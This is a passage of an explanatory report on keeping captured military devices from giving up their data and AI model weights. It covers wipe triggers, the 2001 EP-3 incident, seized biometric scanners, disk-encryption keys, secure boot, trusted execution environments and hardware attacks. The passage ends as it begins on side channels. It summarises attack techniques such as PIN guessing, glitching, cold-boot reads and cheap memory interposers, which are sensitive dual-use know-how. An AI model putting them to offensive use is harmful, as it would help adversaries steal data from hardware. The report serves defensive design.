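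NIST published the final version of the guidelines on 26 September 2025. This version dropped most of the detail on individual techniques but expanded the advice on cryptographic erase. For the dropped detail, it refers readers to IEEE 2883, an industry standard, or to NSA specifications.

NSA is stricter about its own equipment. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) lists two ways to dispose of a solid-state drive: disintegrating it in an approved machine, or burning it at more than 500°C. Neither overwriting nor cryptographic erase is on the list. Cutting the power is enough only for memory that needs power to hold its contents, and NSA allows up to 60 minutes for that. The manual covers routine disposal and leaves emergencies to a separate instruction, but the comparison is still useful because a captured drive, like a discarded one, leaves its owner's control for good, and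 it goes straight to a laboratory. By NSA's standard, cryptographic erase is a good emergency measure but does not fully replace destroying the drive.

Improvised destruction is often less effective than it looks. NIST warns that a laboratory may still be able to read parts of a drive that has been bent or shot through. If a bullet misses the memory chip, the data can survive even though the device looks destroyed.

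### What should set off the wipe

A wipe needs a trigger, and every trigger can miss a real capture or go off when nothing is wrong.

| Trigger | What can defeat it | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | The crew is dead, stunned or unaware of the loss, or a remote command cannot get through | A working radio or map goes dead during a fight |
| Tamper sensor | Its battery is flat, or the captor gets in without disturbing it | The device is useless until someone reloads its keys |
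| Lost link | The captor keeps the link alive, or the device has no power left to react | Jamming alone disables the device |
| Timer | The clock loses power, or the captor works faster | A delayed crew loses its equipment |
| Location | The device has no satellite signal, or a false one | A navigation error wipes a device in friendly hands |
| Impact | The device lands softly, or the crash cuts the power first | A rough landing disables a drone that could fly again |

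Losing the radio link is a particularly poor trigger for wiping drones that carry AI. These drones are meant to resist jamming, but if they wiped themselves whenever they lost the link, the enemy's jammers would bring them down. Crossing the front line cannot be the trigger for a strike drone either, because it is supposed to enter enemy territory. A location trigger suits a tablet better, as long as someone keeps the boundary up to date and the enemy cannot fake the satellite signal.

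Remote wipe commands work well for a phone left in a taxi, but a captor who expects one will put the device in a metal box that blocks radio signals. Anyone who can forge the command can disable every device that obeys it, so each device has to check the command's cryptographic signature before it wipes anything.

Tamper sensors detect a captor's attempt to break into the device. AMD's *Physical Security*, a guide to FIPS 140-3, explains that equipment with tamper response should zeroize its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects an intrusion. At level 4, the sensors must cover the entire enclosure, and the equipment must also protect itself when voltage or temperature leaves the normal range, since attackers use both to make chips malfunction. A drone's battery voltage drops under load and its electronics get very cold in winter, so tight limits will cause false alarms.

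Some drone designs keep the storage key only in memory that needs power, so the key disappears when the battery fails, and no sensor has to detect the crash. The crew loads the key again before the next flight. However, a brief loss of power in the air also erases the key, and a drone that lands with its battery connected keeps its key until the battery runs down.

Designers can also require two triggers before a wipe, such as an impact followed by a lost link. If the two are independent and each gives a false alarm on 1 percent of flights, both do so on only 0.01 percent. But if each detects 90 percent of real captures, the pair detects only 81 percent.

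Whether a sensitive trigger is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy captures the device. Suppose that 30 percent of a drone's flights end in capture, that the trigger wipes 80 percent of the captured drones in time, and that it ruins 2 percent of flights by mistake. In every 100 flights, the trigger prevents 24 losses of data and ruins two missions, so it is worthwhile even if the data on a drone is worth only a tenth as much as a mission. If the enemy captures a tablet on one day in a thousand, the same trigger prevents 0.08 losses in 100 days and disables the tablet twice by mistake. For the trigger to be worthwhile, the data would have to be worth at least 25 times as much as a day's use of the tablet.

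A wipe that usually works can be enough to protect secrets that belong to one device, such as its own keys or its route. But every drone of the same type carries the same model weights, and the enemy needs only one copy. If a wipe works 99 percent of the time and the enemy captures 100 drones, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one still holds the model. For a mass-produced drone, wiping can delay the loss of the model but probably cannot prevent it.

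### The EP-3 in 2001

The best-documented attempt to wipe a military system before capture took place on an American EP-3, a Navy plane that intercepts radio and radar signals. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with the EP-3 over the South China Sea. The EP-3 fell 14,000 feet before the pilot regained full control and landed at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

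The fullest account is a joint assessment by the U.S. Navy and NSA from the summer of 2001. It was among the documents that Edward Snowden took from NSA, and The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) made it public. The U.S. government did not declassify it. The investigators interviewed the whole crew, examined the plane after China returned it, and tried the crew's methods on similar computers.

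According to the assessment, the plane landed 29 minutes after the collision and the crew got off about 26 minutes later, though The Intercept reports about 40 minutes in the air. The crew could not use all of this time to destroy material. They first prepared to bail out, and started destroying material several minutes after the collision, when the pilot told them to get ready to land on water. They largely stopped when they strapped themselves in, and on the ground they did little more than tear up paper and tapes.

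#### What the crew destroyed

The crew did best with the keys. They threw an estimated 95 percent of the sensitive keys and codebooks out of a hatch over the wing. They also zeroized all sixteen encryption devices that stayed on board, overwriting each 128-bit key several times. They didn't smash the devices, but that hardly mattered once the keys were gone. The investigators considered the zeroizing completely effective.

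The plane had six portable computers, and the crew threw out two. Of the four left on board, one was undamaged in a galley cupboard. The crew had thrown another to the floor, but its disk was unharmed. They had hit the other two with an axe, but one disk survived, and the investigators could not rule out that China recovered data from the other. Two of the returned computers had shattered disks, which the investigators concluded Chinese technicians had copied before the disks were shattered.

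Some keys also survived on paper. The crew had no shredder, so they tore the remaining sheets by hand and scattered the pieces around the cabin. American experts later showed that they could reassemble key tape torn this way. The plane also carried nearly a month of keys and codebook pages for dates after the flight.

#### Why so much survived

The investigators mainly blamed a lack of training. Only one crew member had ever taken part in a destruction drill in the air, and eight had no destruction training at all. A copy of the squadron's written plan, with a checklist for each position, was on board, but nobody opened it.

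The crew also lacked tools. Their axe was a blunt hatchet about 40 centimetres long, meant for cutting a way out of the plane. They spent much of their effort breaking screens and controls, which were fragile and within reach, while the more important signal processors behind them survived. Somebody used a metal box full of keys as a hammer until it burst and scattered the keys, which the crew lost time collecting.

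Because of the noise, people wearing helmets could barely hear one another, and many did not learn that the pilot had decided to land at the airfield. The officer responsible for the most sensitive computers believed that the plane would come down in the sea and sink, so the computers stayed on board. Some of the crew thought this was a mistake but did not speak up.

The crew destroyed or erased some things too hastily. Someone passed the pilots' emergency checklists to the back, and the crew destroyed them with the secret papers. The crew also cut power to their only secure link, a satellite radio, which erased its frequencies and left them unable to talk to their headquarters. On the ground, an officer remembered the right frequency, and the crew reported that they had landed, then zeroized the radio's encryption device.

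Staff at a test centre in Maryland dropped similar computers from about 1.5 metres with added force, and had a person weighing 80 to 90 kilograms stamp on laptops until they broke apart. None of the tests did enough damage to rule out recovering the data.

Official accounts differ on whether the crew had enough time. The joint assessment concluded that they had time to throw out everything sensitive. A separate Navy investigation, described in CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*, blamed nobody and noted that the crew were probably still in shock and had "very little time prior to landing". Both accounts are plausible, because half an hour is long enough to push six computers through a hatch but not to work out, in a damaged plane, which ones matter and how to break them.

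The investigators rated the harm to American encryption as low, because its designers expect to lose equipment and make its secrecy depend on keys that change, usually every day. NSA replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours. The last, a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users, took 11 days. The signals-intelligence computers were not designed to be lost. Protecting their data depended entirely on the crew destroying them, and the investigators rated the harm to tactical signals intelligence as medium. One remedy they suggested was to encrypt the laptops, which would have let the crew secure the data without physically destroying the machines.

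### An emergency plan for a command post

A command post today faces the EP-3 crew's problem on a larger scale. The Defense Department's information-security manual, which applies to the Army, requires plans for protecting, removing or destroying classified material in case of enemy action. How much a unit rehearses depends on the risk it faces. The national instruction on emergency destruction, which NSA's 2026 manual still cites, dates from January 2008, before AI servers and large solid-state drives became common in the field.

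The EP-3 investigators also looked at how other units prepared. On the Army's RC-7 surveillance plane, each operator had a checklist for destroying the material in an assigned area. Operators reported to a supervisor when they had finished, and the supervisor told the pilots. This reporting would have fixed one of the worst failures on the EP-3, whose commander left the plane wrongly believing that the crew had destroyed everything.

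The Air Force's RC-135 crews worked in two phases. They first destroyed what they could spare, such as backup disks, and tore up paper for disposal. They then zeroized the encryption equipment, and a supervisor gave one software command that overwrote every loaded disk. This split lets a commander order the first phase early and still have a working aircraft if the danger passes.

The same approach would suit a command post, except for the overwriting. A laptop disk in 2001 held a few gigabytes, but a server with 8-terabyte drives would need almost four and a half hours to overwrite them, even if it wrote to all of them at once at 500 megabytes a second each. The staff would do better to destroy the storage keys, shut the server down so that nothing stays in memory, and keep one secure radio working until they have reported what they are leaving behind.

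A ground unit, unlike the EP-3's crew, can also take the drives along. If it cannot, it can use the Army's AN-M14 incendiary grenade, which is made for destroying equipment and burns at roughly 2,200°C for about 40 seconds. That is far above the 500°C NSA requires for solid-state drives, but only the parts the molten metal reaches get that hot. A grenade on top of a server rack may not destroy the drives at the bottom, so staff need to know beforehand where the drives are. They also need a current list of what is on them. The EP-3's inventory was so incomplete that investigators learned of some classified items only when China returned the plane.

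### Electronics that destroy themselves

In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called Vanishing Programmable Resources to build electronics that work normally until a signal makes them fall apart. PARC, a Xerox laboratory, gave the best-known demonstration in September 2015. Its engineers put a chip on tempered glass, which is under so much internal stress that a single crack spreads through the whole piece. A laser switched on a small heater, the heat cracked the glass, and the chip broke into thousands of fragments within about ten seconds.

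The demonstration showed that a chip can destroy itself on command, but it took place at a conference rather than in a crashed drone. The chip still needed a signal and enough power to run the heater, so it had the same trigger problem as an ordinary wipe. A false alarm would also do more damage, because a technician can reload an erased key but cannot repair a shattered chip.

DARPA later extended the idea to whole aircraft, with a programme for small gliders that would deliver supplies and then disappear. Neither programme is publicly known to have put a self-destructing chip into regular military service. One reason is probably that ordinary zeroization protects a stored key just as well and leaves the device usable. Shattering has a clearer advantage for secrets that a device cannot erase, such as the layout of a classified chip or a key built permanently into its circuits.

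## How does encrypted storage protect a lost device, and where is the key?

Encrypted storage gives a device some protection even when nobody wipes it, but how much depends mostly on where the key is. If the key is on the same circuit board and the device uses it automatically at every start, a captor may only need to turn the device on to unlock the data.

### The keys behind an encrypted disk

Full-disk encryption scrambles everything on a drive, including temporary files and the remains of deleted ones. File encryption covers only chosen files, and can miss copies that a program leaves elsewhere. Most disk encryption applies AES, the standard American cipher, to one small sector of the disk at a time. The calculation includes the sector's number, so two sectors with the same contents look different once encrypted. Ordinary programs need no changes, because the drive or the operating system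 encrypts data when they write it and decrypts it when they read it.

A random data key does this work. The device cannot simply leave that key on the drive, so it encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a second key and stores the wrapped copy. A tablet that uses a passphrase starts like this:

1. The soldier types the passphrase.
2. The tablet turns it into the wrapping key with a deliberately slow calculation. The calculation also uses a random number stored on the drive, called a salt, which stops an attacker from preparing a table of answers in advance.
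3. The tablet unwraps the data key. A built-in check fails if the passphrase was wrong.
4. The tablet holds the data key in working memory, or in the drive's own controller, until it shuts down.

The data key D encrypts the drive's contents. A wrapping key, K = f(passphrase, salt), encrypts D, and the drive stores the result, W = E_K(D), along with the salt. A captor who copies the drive gets W and the salt, but not K or D.

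With two keys, a soldier can change the passphrase without re-encrypting the drive, because the tablet only has to rewrap the 32-byte data key, D. Several people can also each have a wrapped copy of D under their own passphrase, but every extra copy gives an attacker another way to recover D. Changing a passphrase doesn't help against someone who copied the old wrapped key, W, and knows the old passphrase, because he can still recover D, which hasn't changed.

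Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, has one set of requirements for obtaining the user's authorisation and another for the encryption itself. The stated purpose of both is to protect stored data on a lost device. This protection is limited, because a device that is still running when the enemy picks it up has its data key loaded.

### How long a PIN lasts

A six-digit PIN has a million possible values. At ten guesses a second, a captor can try them all in about 28 hours without attacking the cipher itself, and on average will find the right one in half that time.

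If the slow calculation takes a tenth of a second, a captor with one computer can make ten guesses a second. If the wrapping key depends only on the PIN and the salt, he can copy the drive and split the guessing among many computers. A hundred of them could try every six-digit PIN in 17 minutes. Trying every ten-digit PIN would take one computer about 32 years, but a thousand computers only 12 days. A passphrase of six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 would take about seven million years even at a billion guesses a second, but few soldiers will want to type one with cold hands every time the tablet restarts.

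Usually, a security chip derives the encryption key by combining the PIN with a secret number stored in the chip. A captor who copies the drive must still test each PIN on that particular chip, which can limit the rate or number of guesses. At one guess an hour, trying all million six-digit PINs would take 114 years. If the chip destroys its secret after ten failures, the captor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random PIN. But if one soldier in twenty picks one of the ten most obvious PINs, the chance of unlocking a device captured at random from the force is at least 1 in 20, so armies should assign random PINs rather than let soldiers choose them.

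### The scanners in Afghanistan

This protection suits devices like the American biometric scanners used in Afghanistan, because a soldier was normally there to enter a passcode. In August 2021 The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized scanners called HIIDE (Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment) during their offensive. Its sources were a special-operations official and three former members of the US military. The scanners held fingerprints, iris scans and biographical details. US forces had used them to look for insurgents and to check Afghans who worked for the coalition. It was unclear how much data the Taliban had obtained. One veteran thought they might need extra equipment to process it, and feared that Pakistan's intelligence service would help.

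The scanners that the Chaos Computer Club bought online show how little equipment a captor may need to extract data, though the results are not an inventory of what the Taliban hold. *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022) describes four SEEK II (Secure Electronic Enrollment Kit) scanners and two HIIDE 5 scanners, none of which had encrypted storage. The researchers entered the standard password, exported an ordinary database in standard formats, and found the analysis "downright boring". The main database contained 2,632 people, and the devices also held the names and biometric data of two American service members and the coordinates of places where units had used the scanners.

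*HIIDE and SEEK* (kantorkel, snoopy and starbug, 2024) reports that the database contained 2,300 faces, 2,946 iris scans and 24,078 fingerprints, or about nine fingerprints per person. Most of the recorded citizenships were Afghan, and 125 were Iraqi. The database was a watchlist, with instructions that ranged from detaining a person to tracking his movements. Some entries came from combat and others from hiring checks or requests to enter a base, while 2,228 gave no reason. Being on the list therefore didn't prove that someone had helped the Americans, but a captor looking for collaborators might treat it as proof.

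Encryption alone would not have protected these records. If the wrapping key had been derived from the same standard password, anyone with the manual could have unwrapped the data key. Each scanner needed a unique secret that its next owner didn't have.

The Pentagon told the researchers that the weakness was in the hardware and referred them to the manufacturer, HID Global. The manufacturer did nothing, according to linus, and two and a half months later the group was able to order another scanner. The Pentagon's press secretary told the New York Times that the department couldn't confirm the data was authentic and that the device should go back to the military, Gizmodo reports.

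The department had already told its components in a July 2007 memorandum to encrypt all unclassified data on mobile devices unless they had approved it for public release. But the U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) found that the department's biometrics policy did not specify whether scanners counted as mobile devices. Only some commands had encrypted scanners, and staff at US Army Central, which covers the Middle East and Afghanistan, said theirs were unencrypted.

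According to the evaluation, Army staff told inspectors that most SEEK II scanners had encryption, yet all four that the researchers bought had readable storage. Perhaps those four were exceptions, or perhaps nobody had switched on their encryption. The evaluation also reports that the department took HIIDE out of service in 2015, six years before the Taliban reportedly seized some. Old units may still have been in Afghan stores, or the officials may have been calling newer scanners HIIDE.

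Congress later used the defence act for fiscal year 2025 to give the Pentagon 180 days to add encryption standards for biometric devices to its policy, according to *How Biometric Technologies Are Being Used Today*. The same provision requires units to erase the data before they dispose of a scanner.

It is much less certain whether the Taliban have used the seized scanners to find anyone. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* suggests they may have used biometric data in some cases, but it is about the identity and payroll systems they took over, which hold far more data than a handheld device. One former Afghan commander said his captors took his fingerprints to check whether he had been in the military and would have killed him if they had confirmed it. They found no match and released him after 12 days. Biometric Update points out that this could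 mean something had prevented misuse of the data. It could also mean that his record was not in the part of the data they could search.

### Certified equipment and commercial layers

Commercial encryption is enough for unclassified data like the scanners' records. For classified data, US forces have two main options. The older one is Type 1 equipment, which NSA itself certifies for classified information. NSA examines the design in detail, and units have to account for each item and report any loss. Many Type 1 devices use a crypto ignition key, a removable token that the device needs to unlock its own keys. Keeping the token apart from the device can protect the data if the device is lost.

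Type 1 equipment takes a long time to develop and certify. To get newer technology into use faster, NSA runs Commercial Solutions for Classified, a programme that builds protection from layers of commercial products. NSA advertises solutions that units can field "in months, not years". Stored data gets two independent layers of encryption, so a captor who finds a flaw in one product still has to break the other. This works only if the products are really different, because two programs built on the same code are likely to share a flaw that would let the captor break both.

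The current rules are version 5.1.0 of the Data-at-Rest Capability Package, from March 2026. A capability package sets out permitted designs, and the buyer chooses approved products to build them. One common design puts a self-encrypting drive under a layer of software encryption. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists two layers of software full-disk encryption as a new option in this version. This option should help with small computers whose built-in storage can't encrypt itself. However, both layers run on the same processor, so both data keys are in the same working memory, and a captor who can read that memory may get both at once.

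A second layer of encryption also adds little protection against guessing, because a captor can usually tell when he has opened the outer layer and can then attack the inner one separately. If each layer has its own six-digit PIN, trying every PIN for one layer and then the other takes about 56 hours at ten guesses a second. It would take about 3,200 years if he had to guess both together. The second layer is meant to protect the data if one product turns out to have a flaw, and each layer still needs a strong secret. The new version also expands the cases in which users should prove their identity in more than one way, for example with a token as well as a PIN.

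The package is meant to protect a device that is switched off, or on which nobody has yet logged in through both layers. The previous version, 5.0, required each organisation to define when a device had left the continuous physical control of its authorised users and so counted as lost, and when a lost device counted as found. Recovery needs its own rule because a captor can change a tablet's start-up software to record the passphrase and then give the tablet back. The encryption then protects the data only until the owner logs in.

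Version 5.1.0 also has optional features that restrict access by location. A captor can fake satellite signals, so these features work better as an extra check than as a replacement for the key.

This scheme is harder to apply to unattended equipment, because the two layers need two keys and nobody is there to enter them. In *Securing Military Unmanned Vehicles*, Petric still recommends the commercial layers for data stored on unmanned vehicles, combined with a government-certified encryptor for their network traffic. He manages data-storage products at the defence supplier Curtiss-Wright, so he isn't neutral, but the combination is reasonable for vehicles that armies expect to lose fairly often.

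### A drone that restarts alone

A drone's computer can restart in flight if its voltage dips or its software crashes. If its model is on an encrypted drive, the computer then needs the key within seconds, often without a radio link to request it. The central difficulty with encrypting a drone is that if it can unlock the drive without outside help, it can also do so when a captor restarts it on a workbench.

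A device can get its key from five main places. If the enemy captures the device running and unlocked, none of them protects the data, because the device decrypts any file the captor opens. They differ in how well they protect the data in the other two states, and in whether the device can restart by itself.

| Source of the key | Captured switched off | Captured running but locked | Restarts alone? |
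|---|---|---|---|
| Passphrase | Scrambled data, if the passphrase is strong | Key in memory until the power fails | No |
| Removable token | Scrambled data, unless the token is with the device | Key in memory until the power fails | Only with the token left in |
| Key fused into the chip | The device unlocks its own storage when the captor turns it on | Key in use, and the captor can restart as often as he likes | Yes |
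| Key derived from the chip's physical variations | Same as a fused key, but no stored key to read while the power is off | Same as a fused key | Yes |
| Key loaded at launch, held only in memory | Scrambled data | Key in memory until the power fails | No |

As the column for a locked device shows, a passphrase or a launch key gives the captor only one chance to attack the running chip. If the chip loses power during the attack, he is left with encrypted data. With a fused key, he can turn the device back on and try again.

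#### Keys built into the chip

A chip maker or drone maker can write a secret number permanently into a processor by burning microscopic fuses. In a good design, the chip's encryption circuit can use this number but no software can read it. The drone uses the number to decrypt its data key at every start, without anyone's help. A captor who removes the storage chip and reads it elsewhere finds only encrypted data, whereas Ukrainian investigators could simply open the files on the Molniya drone. Nvidia's software for the Jetson computers in Molniya drones supports this kind of disk encryption.

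But a captor usually has the whole drone. When he turns it on, it unlocks its own storage, and his only remaining obstacles are a login screen, a start-up check that blocks unapproved software, and the chip's resistance to physical attack. Each drone should also have a different key fused into its chip. If a maker uses the same key in every chip, the first successful attack unlocks the storage of every drone of that type, including those already captured.

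A chip can also derive its key from its own physical variations, using a physical unclonable function. In one common version, tiny manufacturing differences determine whether each ordinary memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The pattern differs from chip to chip, and each chip reproduces its own pattern fairly well at every start. The key does not exist anywhere when the power is off, so a captor can't find it by examining the fuses under a microscope.

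A single wrong bit makes a key useless, so it isn't enough for the cells to repeat their values fairly well. If each cell has a 5 percent chance of settling the wrong way, a 256-bit key read straight from 256 cells will be right only about twice in a million starts. The chip can instead use 15 cells for each bit. At the factory, it combines the key bit with the value of each cell and stores the 15 results, which should not reveal the bit to someone who lacks the cells. At each start, it combines the stored results with the cells' new values to get 15 votes on the bit, and takes the majority. The whole key then fails about once in 21,000 starts. Real designs use more efficient error-correcting codes, and have to allow for cold and ageing, which make more cells change. Even with a reliable key, the drone still unlocks itself for anyone who turns it on.

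#### Keys loaded at launch

A key held only in working memory is lost when a crash cuts the power, but also when the power dips in flight. The crew can load the key before take-off by typing a PIN or plugging in a token, as long as they remove the token before launch.

A designer can hold the key in a small separate memory with its own capacitor, so that a restart in the air doesn't end the mission. A 10-microfarad capacitor whose voltage can drop by one volt supplies a microamp for ten seconds, which is long enough for the main computer to restart after a voltage dip. A much larger capacitor would preserve the key for hours after a crash, when the captor may already have the drone. The designer can also store the basic flight software on a part of the drive that doesn't need the launch key. The drone could then fly home even if a restart erased the key, though it couldn't recognise targets.

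Recorded video can be protected better, because the drone has to write it but doesn't have to read it again. The base generates a public and a private key, keeps the private one, and gives the drone the public one, which can encrypt but not decrypt. For each short piece of video, the drone makes a random key, encrypts the video with it, encrypts the random key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the random key. Even a captor who takes the drone running and unlocked gets little more than the piece it was recording. This method can't protect the model's weights, since the drone has to read those to use them.

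Whether a launch key is practical depends largely on how long the device works alone. Suppose a computer restarts unexpectedly once every 100 hours on average. An attack drone on a half-hour flight has a 0.5 percent chance of losing its key, which most armies would probably accept. An underwater drone like the Dive-LD, working for ten days, has a 91 percent chance of at least one restart. It can lose its key far from anyone who could reload it, so its designers will probably have to build a key into the chip and rely on the chip to protect it.

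## Can a captor read the model out of a locked device?

Some special ciphers let a processor calculate with encrypted weights, but they slow a neural network down by a factor of thousands, which is too slow for a drone. An ordinary device therefore decrypts the weights into working memory when it starts the model and leaves them there while the model runs. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* distinguishes between stealing a model from stored files and keys and stealing it from a running program that holds the decrypted weights. Disk encryption blocks theft from storage but not from a running program.

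Copying a model's weights out of a device's memory can be very easy. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) loaded two image-recognition models and a small language model onto a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older relative of the computers in Russia's Molniya drones, and copied every byte of their weights from its memory. Naskar needed administrator rights but did not have to exploit a software flaw. The board's main processor shares its memory chips with the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, so anyone who controls the operating system can read the data the GPU is using.

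A captor with a locked device doesn't have administrator rights. He has to get his own software running on the device, read the memory chips directly, or work out the weights from the chip's electrical activity.

### Secure boot and debug ports

Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only software signed by an approved party. Each program checks the next one before handing over control:

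1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip.
2. This program loads the bootloader from storage and checks its signature. The device's maker has burned a fingerprint of the right public key into the chip's fuses, so a captor cannot substitute his own key.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system starts, the chip makes the storage key available, and the device decrypts its model.

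If a check fails, the device stops. Without secure boot, a captor could start the device with his own operating system, and a key fused into the chip might then decrypt the drive. Jetson modules ship with secure boot off. The drone's maker has to turn it on by burning fuses, which is permanent, and a mistake can ruin the module. A small workshop that changes its software every week may well leave it off.

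A valid signature shows who approved the software but not whether the software has flaws. A captor can install an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the device uses a counter to reject old versions. He can also try to make the chip skip a check by disturbing its voltage at the right moment, which is called glitching. Glitching often fails and sometimes destroys the chip, but a captor with a crate of identical drones can try again on another one.

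Flaws in the first program a chip runs are the worst, because nobody can change that program after the chip leaves the factory. In 2018 security researchers published such a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch and in an early Jetson module. Nvidia could correct new chips but not the ones it had already sold.

Server chips have had similar trouble. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's small security processor, then read out a secret seed. The chip derives the keys that prove its identity from this seed, and the rest of the chip's security also depends on it.

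Debug ports are a simpler way to reach the model. Engineers use them during development to stop a processor and inspect its memory. Before delivery, the maker should close them by burning a fuse, or make them accept only signed requests. If the maker forgets, the captor may be able to read the weights without defeating any signature checks.

### Encrypted memory

Even if the captor cannot run his own software, he may be able to get at the memory chips, which on most boards are separate from the processor. Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after the power is cut, and for longer when they are cold. A cold-boot attack reads the contents before they fade. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier cold-boot attack that recovered a model's weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in AI accelerator.

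The remedy is to have the processor encrypt whatever it writes to memory and decrypt it when reading it back. This can be slow for neural networks, which often fetch small pieces of data. If the hardware has to fetch and decrypt a whole page of 4,096 bytes to get 128 bytes of weights, it moves 32 times as much data as it needs. Naskar proposes decrypting 64 bytes at a time on the way into the AI accelerator, so that readable weights exist only inside the chip. This would reduce memory speed by a projected 1.6 percent.

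Nobody has built this chip, and the 1.6 percent is calculated from delays that Naskar measured on existing hardware. The comparison with whole pages makes the alternatives look worse than they are, because the memory encryption in Intel and AMD server chips works on 16-byte blocks. The design would stop a captor from reading the memory chips, but Naskar does not address glitching or attacks on the inside of the processor.

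### Running a network in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor where secrets can be used in isolation from the rest of the software. On Arm chips, which power most phones and many drones, the usual version is TrustZone. It divides the system into a normal world, which runs the operating system, and a secure world with its own reserved memory. If the weights are in the secure world, even an administrator in the normal world cannot read them.

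The main difficulty is that the GPU usually belongs to the normal world. *TEE-X* (2026), a system for running vision models in TrustZone, runs them on the CPU because using the GPU could expose the weights. Its tests used one CPU core at 2.2 gigahertz, which might do 35 billion operations a second at best. The small detector YOLOv8 Nano needs about 9 billion operations for one picture, so each picture would take at least a quarter of a second. The GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano could in theory do the same work in 7 milliseconds. A drone diving at 30 metres a second would travel about 20 centimetres while the GPU processed a picture, and at least 7.5 metres while the CPU core did.

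Memory is scarce too. In Naskar's example, a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has only 6 left for everything else if the secure world reserves 2. A 4.5-gigabyte language model, which barely fits on a Jetson Orin Nano, would not fit in those 2 gigabytes.

Newer designs slow the model less. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) tested an Arm architecture that isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Running a model inside it added 17 to 22 percent overhead in total, which would reduce 30 pictures a second to about 25. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes SecDeep, a system that connects AI accelerators securely to TrustZone so the model keeps more of its speed. Most drone makers could probably accept losing a fifth of the speed, but not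 losing the GPU.

### Physical attacks on servers

Trusted execution environments in servers are mostly meant to protect a customer from the cloud company that runs the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, explains that the design depends on whoever physically hosts the hardware not attacking it. That assumption no longer holds once an enemy captures a command-post server and becomes its host.

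Researchers have recently shown that such attacks can be cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker watch the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 and was built with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack worked on recent Intel and AMD server chips with the latest security updates.

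The data on these wires is encrypted, but the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An attacker can use this to match ciphertexts to known values. Suppose a program calculates a table of 16 values, then looks up one value for each piece of a secret key. The attacker records each entry's ciphertext when the program writes it and recognises it when the program reads it back, which reveals the secret key piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key, which a machine uses to prove what hardware and software it is running, from a single signing operation. With it, they could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

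A dictionary is much less useful for reading weights directly, because a 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, which have 2^128 possible combinations. The captor would do better to target the key that decrypts the model, or to use a forged attestation to get that key from a key server, if the machine's loss hasn't yet been reported to that server.

The captor also has to switch the server off to fit the interposer. If staff have to type a passphrase to start the server, he is left with an encrypted drive and no useful traffic to intercept. The attack is much more dangerous against a server that unlocks itself at startup.

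KU Leuven researchers built an even cheaper interposer, for less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address he controls. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the same repetitive encryption and concludes that fixing the problem requires changes to the processor's hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat such physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigation. Excluding them is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but an army that buys these servers for the field has to provide the physical protection itself.

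### Tamper sensing and US anti-tamper policy

Tamper sensors can provide some of that protection by wiping the keys when someone opens the case. To protect weights in use, the sensors have to enclose the processor, the memory and the wires between them. A common method is to wrap the board in a mesh of fine conductors, so that a drill breaks one of them. The mesh needs power at all times, heat has to escape through it, and technicians can no longer repair the board. Such a mesh may suit a command-post server or an expensive aircraft, but it is hard to justify for a targeting module that costs $50 to $100.

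US policy leaves this choice to each weapons programme. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last changed in December 2020, defines anti-tamper as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information. Delay is a sensible goal for a model, because retraining may make the captured version worthless within weeks or months. The directive calls for anti-tamper "when warranted", depending on how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. It requires evaluators from outside the programme to check the protection, and covers exports and urgent battlefield purchases as well as ordinary programmes.

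The directive does not mention AI or model weights. It takes its definition of critical program information from the Department of Defense instruction *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015). The definition covers elements of a capability that give US forces a technical advantage, and its examples include software algorithms. Weights can fit this definition, but they do not automatically qualify. An open-weight model gives US forces no advantage, but it might after secret training on radar images.

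According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, the programme manager approves the list of critical information, and then so does the official who decides whether the programme may proceed. The protections go into an anti-tamper plan. These plans are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many programmes list a model's weights as critical information.

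A cheap drone is a difficult case for this policy because it is very likely to be captured but does not look valuable enough to deserve much protection. If the same model runs on an expensive aircraft, protecting only the aircraft achieves little, since the enemy can get the model from the drone. The directive requires a department-wide comparison of how programmes protect the same critical information. That comparison could reveal this gap, but only if the programmes list the model as critical information.

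### How a chip gives away its calculations

A side-channel attack infers secrets from a chip's physical by-products, such as power use or electromagnetic emissions. In principle, it can work even if secure boot has no flaws and the memory is encrypted, because the processor still has to calculate with the decrypted weights.

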